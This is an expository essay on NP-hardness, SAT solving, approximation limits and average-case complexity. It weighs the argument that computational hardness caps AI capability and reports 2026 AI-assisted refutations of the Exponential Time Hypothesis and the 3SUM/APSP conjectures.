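# NP-hardness and the structure of real-world problem instances

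## The claim that hard problems limit clever agents, and the concepts behind it

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory a computation needs grow with the size of its input. One of its founding results concerns Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a fast method for all SAT formulas would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

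Engineers nevertheless translate questions about chip designs, software and plans into SAT formulas, and programs called SAT solvers answer many of them. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a 2012 paper by the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen, whose program solved a satellite-planning benchmark using a formula with 19.89 million variables. The search took 14.5 seconds, without undoing any choices. Trying every setting of the variables would have required 2 to the power of 19.89 million trials.

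Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, described two communities that seemed to contradict each other. Theorists were sure that SAT is hard, while people who build solvers were sure that they could handle most instances from real applications. At a workshop that year, Ed Clarke, who won the Turing Award for work on verification, was among those who claimed that solvers could handle all naturally arising instances. Both communities can be right, because SAT can be hard as a problem even if solvers can handle the particular inputs that arise in practice.

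The same distinction determines how much we can infer about artificial intelligence from NP-hardness. Several writers have argued that the important tasks are so hard, in the technical sense, that even a far more capable machine would get only a little further than people.

### Problems, instances and running time

A *problem* is a general question, such as whether a formula is satisfiable. An *instance* is one particular input to it, such as a specific formula. Complexity theorists usually measure an algorithm by its worst-case complexity, which is how its running time grows with input size on the hardest inputs of each size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps is multiplied by a constant factor each time n goes up by one, as with 2ⁿ.

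The argument about AI is persuasive mainly because exponential running times grow so quickly that faster hardware helps little. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs n² steps finishes an input of size 100 in ten microseconds. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 13 days at size 50, about 37 years at size 60 and some 40 trillion years at size 100. On a machine a thousand times faster, the n² algorithm could handle inputs about 32 times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ algorithm could handle inputs only ten units larger, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

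*P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017), a survey of the field, gives the standard definitions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the witness is a satisfying assignment, which the computer checks by plugging in the values and seeing whether the formula comes out true. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer itself.

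A problem is *NP-hard* if a black box that solved it instantly would let a computer solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. "Does this map have a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres through every city?" is NP-complete because it is NP-hard and a proposed tour is easy to check, which puts it in NP. "Find the shortest tour" is also NP-hard, but it is not in NP because NP contains only yes-or-no questions.

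A SAT formula is usually a list of *clauses*. Each clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. Here is a formula with three variables:

- x or y
- not x, or z
- not x, or y
- not y, or not z

Suppose x is true. The second clause then forces z to be true and the third forces y to be true, which breaks the fourth. So x must be false. The first clause then forces y to be true, the fourth forces z to be false, and all four clauses hold. This is the only solution, and adding a fifth clause, "x or z", rules it out. Anyone can check the solution of the four-clause formula at a glance, but checking that the five-clause formula has none requires going through the reasoning or trying all eight settings. That is easy with three variables, but with a million, a proof that no solution exists may be far too long to write down.

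Planners and schedulers more often use *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP), which means optimising a linear objective under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and three jobs, of 5, 4 and 3 hours, and wants to finish as early as possible. For each job, let x be 1 if the job goes on machine A and 0 if it goes on machine B. Let T be the finishing time. The task is to make T as small as possible, subject to

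- 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ T
- 5(1 − x₁) + 4(1 − x₂) + 3(1 − x₃) ≤ T

If the workshop could split jobs, each machine would get six hours of work and T would be 6. Since it can't, the best schedule puts the 5-hour job on one machine and the remaining two on the other, so T is 7.

The scheduling problem is NP-hard even with only two machines, where n jobs can be assigned in 2ⁿ ways, but many of its instances are easy. When the durations are modest whole numbers, a program can take the jobs one at a time and keep a list of the total loads that machine A might have reached so far. For a thousand jobs of at most 100 hours each, the list never grows beyond about 100,000 entries, and the program can solve the problem in roughly a hundred million simple steps. If the durations are numbers with hundreds of digits, the list can double with every job. A workshop does not have jobs like that, so the problem's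 NP-hardness does not affect it in practice.

All of this assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The question was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Expectations of a proof have changed quickly. In June, Fortnow (2026), in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, saw no viable approach and expected no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. In November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had treated as an easier preliminary problem since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, after it had fallen from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow SAT must be. A day later he wrote that a proof of P ≠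 NP "is not far".

A proof that P = NP would not automatically be useful. An algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use in practice.

### From hardness to a limit on AI

Stripped down, the argument goes like this:

1. The tasks that matter to an intelligent agent, such as planning, scheduling, design and proving theorems, are NP-hard or harder.
2. Any agent can solve an NP-hard task only when the instance is small.
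3. So an agent far better than people will solve only slightly larger cases than people can.

Gwern, who rejects the argument, spells it out in eight steps. According to the later steps, solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly larger rewards. How much a slightly better solution is worth depends more on competition and markets than on complexity theory.

The novelist Ramez Naam made the best-known version of this claim in two blog posts. Hertling (2014) published a rebuttal that February, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a still smarter one, and so on, ever faster. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated text of the first post, he objects that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His example is chemistry, where exact modelling of a molecule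 is out of reach beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest and crudest approximations take time that grows as N². Suppose that designing intelligence also grows as N². Then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

Each improvement factor is the square root of the one before, so they run 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on. The factors after the initial 2 multiply to 2 to the power of (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), which is 2. This ceiling would be 1.41 if the difficulty grew as N³, and if it grew linearly the gains would never shrink. In the original post, Naam treated the second factor, 1.41, as the successor's level of intelligence, compared with 2 for its designer, and concluded that each AI could build only something 70% as intelligent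 as itself. Gwern points out that such an AI could copy itself and get 100%, which refutes the original version but not the updated one. He also objects to both versions because Naam holds computing power fixed from one generation to the next, and an AI that can acquire more machines isn't limited in that way.

A more basic difficulty with treating this as an argument from NP-hardness is that an N² task is polynomial, and so in P. Naam's example is about diminishing returns. He brings in NP-hardness in the follow-up post, where he lists the travelling salesman problem, quantum simulation and some cases of protein folding as exponentially difficult, and suggests that raising intelligence may well be too. He may be right, but no theorem shows this, because "raise intelligence" is not a problem with defined instances.

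Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued more loosely, in a passage Gwern quotes, that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people who can push forward that boundary need not fear running out of work for now. This assumes that those people are exempt from the limit. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson discusses the closely related claim that P ≠ NP would make human mathematicians irreplaceable, which he calls a "forehead-bangingly common misunderstanding". He thinks P ≠ NP suggests only that machines that overtake us will, like us, lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery.

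Keith Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, avoids Myhrvold's mistake by applying the limit to everyone. In his 2025 essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that hardness has a definition from which people can prove theorems, while "intelligence" does not, and that intractability results hold however smart the agent is. He concludes that people who want barriers around an AI should build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, and that even without deliberate barriers, naturally occurring hard problems will limit an AI much as they limit humans.

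The proposal about deliberate barriers is better supported than the one about natural barriers, because a cryptographer can choose the instances. Adams's examples of natural barriers are routing, satisfiability and packing a bag of limited capacity. He is right that these problems are NP-hard, but people routinely solve very large instances of routing and satisfiability, and he gives no evidence about how often an AI would encounter the hard instances.

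This dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether the hardness theorems constrain agents on the instances they actually meet. The second is whether, if so, the theorems limit every agent to about the same level. If the answer to either question is no, the argument fails in its general form.

### Whether the theorems bind on the instances that arise

Gwern's main reply is that a hardness proof concerns algorithms that are deterministic, give exactly optimal answers and work on every instance, including the worst. An agent can usually give up one of these requirements. It can accept an algorithm that is slow on rare inputs. It can also specialise. For example, no method that sorts by comparing pairs of items can beat roughly n log n steps, but a program that knows its items are ordinary numbers can sort them in time proportional to n. It can settle for nearly optimal answers, such as a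 tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Or it can change the task, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that the robots don't need to be good at finding their way.

These ways around NP-hardness do not always work. Aaronson notes that many NP problems cannot even be approximated reasonably closely in polynomial time unless P = NP, and that randomness probably adds no fundamental power. He accepts that special structure or symmetry sometimes makes real instances easy, but points to cryptography as a field devoted to preventing this.

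The success of solvers is also somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the instances they receive may have been selected for being solvable. Lipton passes on a suggestion that chip designers may revise a design until the solver can verify it. Paul Beame, a complexity theorist who helped with Lipton's post, advised some skepticism about Clarke's claim. He said that SAT solvers work "except when they fail", and that nobody understands why they fail. Aaronson sees a bias on a larger scale, in that people do not attempt searches they believe to be hopeless, so those searches never appear in anyone's record of failures. For example, nobody is looking for a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia within a reasonable time, although such a program would be easy to check.

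Another of his examples, from 2017, was a brute-force search for a formal proof, up to a billion lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis. Basu and Sabin report that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof of the hypothesis, made with the help of the company's model Claude. Deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof of a given length is still NP-complete, but this instance was solved. One case doesn't show how many other searches people have wrongly dismissed as infeasible, but it is evidence against assuming that a famous instance must be hard because the general problem is.

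Fortnow distinguishes the mathematical conjecture from the everyday hope behind it, that solutions that are easy to check should also be easy to find. He thinks that, in the everyday sense, AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the good consequences of P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. If he is right, the theorems do not prevent a good deal of useful work.

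### Whether they bind every agent equally

If some important task consists of hard instances, a theorem about all algorithms applies to human brains as well as machines, at least if brains do nothing that a computer could not imitate. Some agents may still perform the task much better than others. Aaronson gives the example of robots bent on defeating humanity. They would need to be smarter than us, with imperfect heuristics (rules of thumb that carry no guarantee) better than those we evolved, but they would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

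Chess and Go, on boards of arbitrary size, are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Gwern is right that Myhrvold undercut his own argument by naming both as games that machines already play at superhuman level, but the machines did not get around the hardness. The hardness result does not apply to a standard board, which has one fixed size, and the programs do not play perfectly even there. They win by playing better than people, which the result does not rule out.

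Gwern also appeals to constant factors, such as faster hardware and better code, which complexity theory deliberately ignores. These can add up to several orders of magnitude, which he thinks is enough to double an agent's manageable input size or multiply it by ten. This claim is too strong. For an algorithm that truly needs 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold speed-up adds only ten variables, as Naam would predict. The same speed-up would add about 69 million variables for a hypothetical algorithm Aaronson mentions, which takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps and is also exponential. So knowing that an algorithm takes exponential time is not enough to conclude that a better agent solves only slightly larger cases. One also has to know the base, which for a given family of instances depends on the algorithm.

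Agents can differ much more in their algorithms than in their speed. In the comments under his post, Lipton imagines someone who keeps handing you graphs (networks of points and links) and asks you to colour the points with four colours so that no two linked points match. The problem is NP-hard, yet you succeed every time because every graph you receive is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no links crossing, and four colours always suffice for a planar graph. In Lipton's imagined world nobody has thought of planarity yet, so your success seems mysterious. Whoever came up with the concept could colour all of these graphs in polynomial time, while a rival without it might still be searching through colourings, and a faster computer would help the rival very little.

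## What worst-case theorems prove and what they leave open

NP-hardness is a property of an infinite collection of instances, never of one instance. For SAT, the theorem is that if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm gives the wrong answer on some formulas. Which formulas those are depends on the algorithm. No single formula defeats every algorithm, because either a program that always prints "satisfiable" or one that always prints "unsatisfiable" is right about it. An algorithm can also be fast and correct on a restricted collection of instances without contradicting any hardness theorem. For example, all planar graphs can be coloured quickly with four colours.

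The theorem also leaves open how common the failures are. There must be infinitely many, because a programmer could fix a finite number by storing the right answers in a table. A 1991 theorem of Mitsunori Ogiwara and Osamu Watanabe implies that the number of failures up to a given formula length cannot stay below any fixed power of that length. But the number of formulas grows exponentially with length, so the failures could still be a vanishing fraction of them. Average-case complexity, a separate theory with its own assumptions, addresses whether typical instances are hard.

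The theorem also doesn't apply at any fixed size. An algorithm could be fast on every formula with up to a million variables and slow only beyond that. It could even be fairly fast everywhere, since P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial running times. A hypothetical SAT algorithm that takes n^(log log n) steps, with base-2 logarithms, has a running time that grows faster than every polynomial. Yet it would finish a formula with a thousand variables in about nine billion steps, while trying every setting takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theory also ignores constant factors, however large. A running time is O(n²) if it stays below some fixed multiple of n², whether that multiple is 3 or 10¹⁰⁰.

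### When good solutions are hard too

For some problems, even the nearly optimal answers that Gwern suggests settling for are hard to guarantee. Theorists usually prove this with a *gap reduction*, and the travelling salesman problem gives a simple example. Given n towns, some pairs of which are joined by a road, deciding whether a round trip along the roads can visit every town exactly once is NP-complete. The reduction sets the distance between two towns to 1 km if a road joins them and 1,000n km if not. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour is n km long. If it doesn't, every tour includes at least one missing road and is longer than 1,000n km. An algorithm that always found a tour within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest would therefore tell the two cases apart, and so solve an NP-complete problem. The same argument works for any fixed factor, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time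 algorithm can guarantee one.

These distances are bizarre, because a detour of 2 km may replace a direct journey of 1,000n km. When the towns are points in the plane and distances are straight lines, finding the shortest tour is still NP-hard, but Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of it, such as 1%. His method lays a randomly placed grid over the map, divides it into ever smaller squares, and considers only tours that cross the sides of the squares at a limited number of chosen points. The restriction lengthens the best tour only slightly on average, and the algorithm can find the best restricted tour by combining solutions for small squares into solutions for larger ones. So whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the shortest tour closely, or at all, depends on which distances are allowed.

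MAX-3SAT lies between these extremes. The task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible in a formula where each clause has three different variables. If you set each variable by coin toss, a clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, which has probability 1/8, so on average you satisfy 7/8 of the clauses. A program can guarantee this fraction without randomness by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses.

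In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8, even when some setting satisfies them all. His proof builds on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. In an unsatisfiable formula, some setting may still satisfy all but one clause in a million. The PCP theorem shows how to translate any formula into a new one so that, if the original was unsatisfiable, every setting of the new one breaks at least a fixed fraction of its clauses. Håstad raised that fraction to almost one eighth, the largest possible.

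A method as simple as coin-tossing has an optimal guarantee, but this is again a worst-case result. It rules out a program that guarantees 88% on every satisfiable formula, but leaves open the possibility of one that reaches 99.9% on every formula an engineer ever gives it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Because P ≠ NP excludes only polynomial running times, theorists who wanted to know how slow SAT must be needed a stronger assumption. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three entries. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form of ETH, that there is a constant c above zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring factors polynomial in the formula's length. People had long known algorithms faster than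 2ⁿ. ETH allows still faster ones, but implies that the base of the exponential cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) adds that the base has to approach 2 as clauses get longer.

Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026, internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently found algorithms that run in 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. According to the provenance note to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Company researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI announced its own proof on 26 October. Both companies also wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This check doesn't establish that the formal statement expresses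 the intended result, so Szeider examined OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that it does, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which also decides satisfiability. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n) for clauses of any fixed length.

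Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the idea behind OpenAI's main-text algorithm using a formula with two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". The formula has five solutions, four with y true and one with y false and both x and z true. Because both clauses contain y, you can't count the solutions of each clause separately and multiply the counts.

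You can now replace y in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number you choose. With true as 1 and false as 0, a clause "a or b" scores 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Multiplying the two clause scores and adding the products over all eight settings gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the line's slope, −2, you can work back to the total at T = 0, which is the original formula's solution count, 5.

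For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of much higher degree. The algorithm reconstructs the polynomial from its values and rates of change at several choices of T where the formula almost splits into small groups of variables. As n grows, each group holds a smaller fraction of the variables, so the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n.

Anthropic's algorithm works differently. As *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes it, the algorithm turns the count into one enormous sum over a network of K linked tables, rewrites that as a combination of sums that are easier to compute, merges groups of tables and repeats. The gain comes slowly because each extra level of recursion squares K but divides the exponent by only about √2, so halving the exponent takes two levels and raises K to its fourth power.

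### What the new bound is worth

If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent in the bound is n multiplied by log log n / √log n. For a million variables, log n is 19.9, log log n is 4.32 and √log n is 4.46, so the factor is about 0.97. The algorithm would need about 2^967,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. For 10^10000 variables, the factor falls to 0.08.

The hidden constant multiplies this factor, so with even a modest constant the gain appears only at enormous numbers of variables. Dias and Lima, using natural logarithms as OpenAI's preprint does, calculate that the general bound drops below 2ⁿ only beyond about 10³² variables if the constant is 2, 10¹²⁶ if it is 3 (more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe) and 10^3517 if it is 10.

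Accounts differ on where Anthropic's algorithm first beats brute force. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, attributes a figure of 10^10000 variables to Anthropic's own analysis. Majdoddin reports the remark in Anthropic's paper as log m > 8000, where m is the number of clauses, which means at least 10^2400 clauses. The discrepancy is huge but has no practical importance. Majdoddin also calculated the sizes at which the proved bound overtakes the best earlier algorithms, then lowered them by improving the construction. Szeider calculated the size below which OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search.

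| Algorithm | Source | Smallest size at which a gain is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, formulas with as many clauses as variables | Majdoddin | 2^33,858 clauses, lowered to 2^420 |
| Anthropic, all 3-SAT formulas | Majdoddin | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, lowered to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) |
| OpenAI, version in the appendix | Szeider | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, version in the main text | Szeider | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |

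Better engineering probably won't close this gap, and a useful algorithm would need a further idea. Majdoddin proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a broad family containing Anthropic's can yield a gain on general 3-SAT instances with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, whatever its constants.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Earlier in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two hypotheses about problems already in P. 3SUM asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the algorithm taught in courses takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network, and the classical algorithms take about n³. Decades of work had sped these algorithms up only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n. Theorists conjectured that the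 exponents 2 and 3 were optimal, and used the conjectures to explain why faster algorithms for many other problems had not been found. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

Claude discovered the algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. Its core is a way to multiply two long, thin matrices when you want only some entries of the product. Standard fast methods compute the whole product. The new one starts from an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and skips every intermediate step that contributes only to unwanted entries. This saves little for most identities, but in Schönhage's, many wanted entries share intermediate results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities but missed this usable structure.

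The practical gain is tiny. For 3SUM on a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the step count by 1.6%. For APSP on a million points, the reduction is 0.7%. The 3SUM step count would be halved only at about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so the new algorithms are slower than the old ones at any realistic size.

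These algorithms may not stay in their current form. Within days, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) shortened the central argument from about 18 pages to 7 with the help of a swarm of AI agents, but its exponents are weaker. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a five-page solution for 3SUM that uses little more than repeated addition and subtraction. It also extends to finding k numbers with a given sum, for every odd k, where Alman and Vassilevska Williams had made no progress. Simpler algorithms often have smaller constants, but nobody has shown that any of these is fast in practice.

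Engineers were solving SAT formulas with millions of variables while most theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its refutation has not made that work faster. An asymptotic bound describes how running time grows as inputs grow without limit, so neither a high bound nor a low one determines the running time at the sizes people use.

For the argument about AI, the refutations matter more as a warning about evidence. Nobody had proved ETH or the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. People believed them largely because many able researchers had failed to find better algorithms, and those failures turned out to reflect the researchers' limits more than the limits of computation. P ≠ NP has more support, but some of it is of the same kind.

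### Which lower bounds have lost their support

NP-hardness results would remain valid even if ETH were false, because proving a problem NP-hard means translating every problem in NP into it, and those translations don't depend on ETH. Refuting ETH would not by itself settle P versus NP, since ETH implies P ≠ NP but not the other way round. Håstad's 7/8 limit would also hold, because it assumes only P ≠ NP.

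Brunner and colleagues estimate that hundreds, if not thousands, of bounds depended on ETH or SETH. All of them have lost their support, and some are now known to be false. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm for Cluster Editing, in which you add or remove at most k links to turn a network into separate, fully linked groups, could have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one. Vertex Cover (choosing the fewest points that touch every link) and Independent Set (choosing the most points with no links between them) also inherit subexponential algorithms.

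Other bounds have only become open questions. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The natural way to express connectedness in a SAT formula takes about n log n variables, and at that size the new bound is no longer subexponential in n. For tours in the plane, Arora's algorithm is proved and still stands, but the claim that no algorithm could handle very small error margins much faster than the best known ones relied on Gap-ETH, a variant of ETH that fails if ETH does. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) lists this among the reopened questions.

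For 3SUM and APSP, the effect depends on the direction of the translation. Theorists had shown that many problems, such as comparing two labelled trees, are equivalent to APSP, and the translations that were evidence of their hardness now give faster algorithms for all of them. A translation that runs only from 3SUM to another problem gives no faster algorithm for that problem, but it is no longer a reason to think the problem is hard. For example, nobody knows any longer whether finding three points on a line among n points in the plane needs about n² steps.

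Much of the ETH literature still holds in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, SAT on formulas of length L cannot be solved in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

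Proofs based on ETH then carry over to the Satisfiability Hypothesis with slightly weaker bounds. Suppose a proof translates a formula with s variables and clauses into a graph with n points. If n is about s, as in the proof for colouring a graph with three colours, ETH rules out running times of 2^o(n), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^0.99). If n is about s², as in the proof for finding a round trip through every point of a planar graph, ETH rules out 2^o(√n), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^0.49). The hypothesis also implies that, for some fixed level of accuracy, no algorithm can approximate MAX-3SAT that well in 2^(m^0.99) steps on m clauses. It does not yield the bounds that depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent.

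A hypothesis related to SETH also remains unrefuted. It concerns formulas with clauses of any length, and the new algorithms work only when clause length is fixed. But theorists don't know how to derive most of the old bounds from it.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis is a conjecture, and theorists disagree about whether an equivalent form of it is reasonable, according to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree*. Brunner and colleagues have sketched weaker hypotheses to use if it turns out to be false. Lower bounds that need no hypothesis would avoid this problem, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such bounds for general-purpose computers as "far beyond current techniques".

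## Theories of average, perturbed and stable inputs

Worst-case theorems leave open whether typical instances are hard, and proving anything about typical instances requires defining them first. Theorists have modelled them as random draws from a probability distribution, as arbitrary instances with a little noise added, and as instances whose best solution is clearly better than the others. All three models have led to theorems, but they are hard to match to the inputs that engineers have.

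### Easy on average

Some NP-complete problems are easy on random inputs. One is deciding whether a network has a path that visits every point exactly once. When a coin toss determines whether each pair of points is linked, this problem can be solved in linear time on average, as Hirahara (2021) notes in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*.

Results like this depend on the distribution. In 1986 Leonid Levin made the dependence explicit by defining a *distributional problem*, which is a problem paired with a probability distribution over its instances. He also had to define "easy on average". Polynomial expected running time doesn't work as a definition, because whether an algorithm meets it can depend on the machine. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) give an example in *Average-Case Complexity*. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input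 except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all inputs are equally likely, the bad one has probability 1/2ⁿ and adds one step to the average. Now run the algorithm on a machine that needs t² steps to simulate t steps of the first. The bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, so the expected running time is now exponential.

Levin's definition, in an equivalent form, requires that the probability of a run longer than T steps be at most p(n)/T^c, for some polynomial p and some constant c > 0. Slow inputs can exist, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) explains this as a contest between the solver and someone who draws instances at random, hoping to find one that takes the solver T steps. Finding such an instance must take an amount of time comparable to T, up to a polynomial.

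Levin also found a distributional problem that plays much the same role as SAT does in worst-case theory. If it is easy on average, so is every NP problem under every distribution whose probabilities a computer can calculate quickly. Impagliazzo and Levin later extended this result to every *samplable* distribution, meaning one from which a fast program can draw instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that every distribution occurring in nature is samplable, which would mean the theory also covers industrial instances.

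The theory of average-case completeness reveals little about real-world instances. Its standard complete problem, deciding whether some sequence of guesses makes a given program accept a given input within t steps, is artificial. Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote that nobody had yet discovered how to apply the theory to natural problems with natural distributions. For a particular industry, nobody can even write down the distribution of inputs. Impagliazzo warned that analysing algorithms on "nice" distributions does not capture how hard real inputs are.

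### Five worlds, and a sixth

Impagliazzo sorted the possible answers to the main open questions into five worlds. He illustrated them with Professor Grouse, the teacher in the story who asked the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100. To get revenge, Grouse looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer Grouse can later show to the class.

| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
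|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss can solve anything whose answer the class could check |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution | Hard problems exist, but Grouse needs about as long to find one as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | Grouse can stump Gauss but doesn't know the answer either |
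| Minicrypt | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Grouse can stump Gauss and then show the answer |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel | Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree aloud, in front of Gauss, on a problem that only they can solve |

Impagliazzo pointed out that in Heuristica the time to solve a problem may depend on the time it took to think it up. This can make Heuristica worse than Algorithmica, although the two seem nearly as good as each other because people in real life have no reason to search for hard instances. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. The total time then triples with every round, and after ten rounds it is 59,049 times the time spent thinking up the first problem. A similar difficulty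 arises in chip design. A designer wants an algorithm that works on the smallest possible circuits, and those may be exactly the rare instances on which it fails.

The real world does not look much like Heuristica either. Fortnow's view that we already enjoy most of the benefits of P = NP, with cryptography intact, goes back to a 2020 post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, where he called this combination "Optiland". His examples included the shortest tour through nearly 50,000 British pubs, machine translation and protein structure prediction. In a later post on the blog, *rethinking hueristica* (2024), he explained why Optiland isn't one of Impagliazzo's worlds. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, so a world cannot be both Heuristica and Cryptomania.

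Optiland involves no contradiction, however, because it only requires NP problems to be easy on the instances people want solved, whereas Heuristica requires them to be easy under *every* samplable distribution, including those that cryptographers design to be hard. Commenters on the 2020 post made a similar point: people create encryption keys by multiplying two large primes so that the product will be hard to factor, but nobody chose the locations of England's pubs to make the shortest tour of them hard to find. Fortnow wanted a new world, perhaps called "Practica", that would describe this situation mathematically. He admitted that he had no answer and didn't know the right questions.

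### From worst-case to average-case hardness

In 2021 Hirahara still listed as open the question of whether a proof of P ≠ NP would show that we don't live in Heuristica. The natural approach is a reduction. Suppose a solver handles most random instances of some NP problem. The reduction would turn an arbitrary SAT formula into a batch of instances for that solver, then use the solver's answers to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. If this always worked, a good average-case solver would give a good worst-case solver, and P ≠ NP would imply that no such average-case solver exists.

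Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that one broad class of reductions almost certainly cannot derive the average-case hardness of an NP problem from worst-case NP-hardness. Reductions in this class fix all their questions to the solver in advance and use only its answers. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states that such a reduction from an NP-hard problem would put coNP inside NP/poly. Few theorists believe this inclusion, which would give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof of unsatisfiability that a computer could check quickly with the help of one extra string for each formula length.

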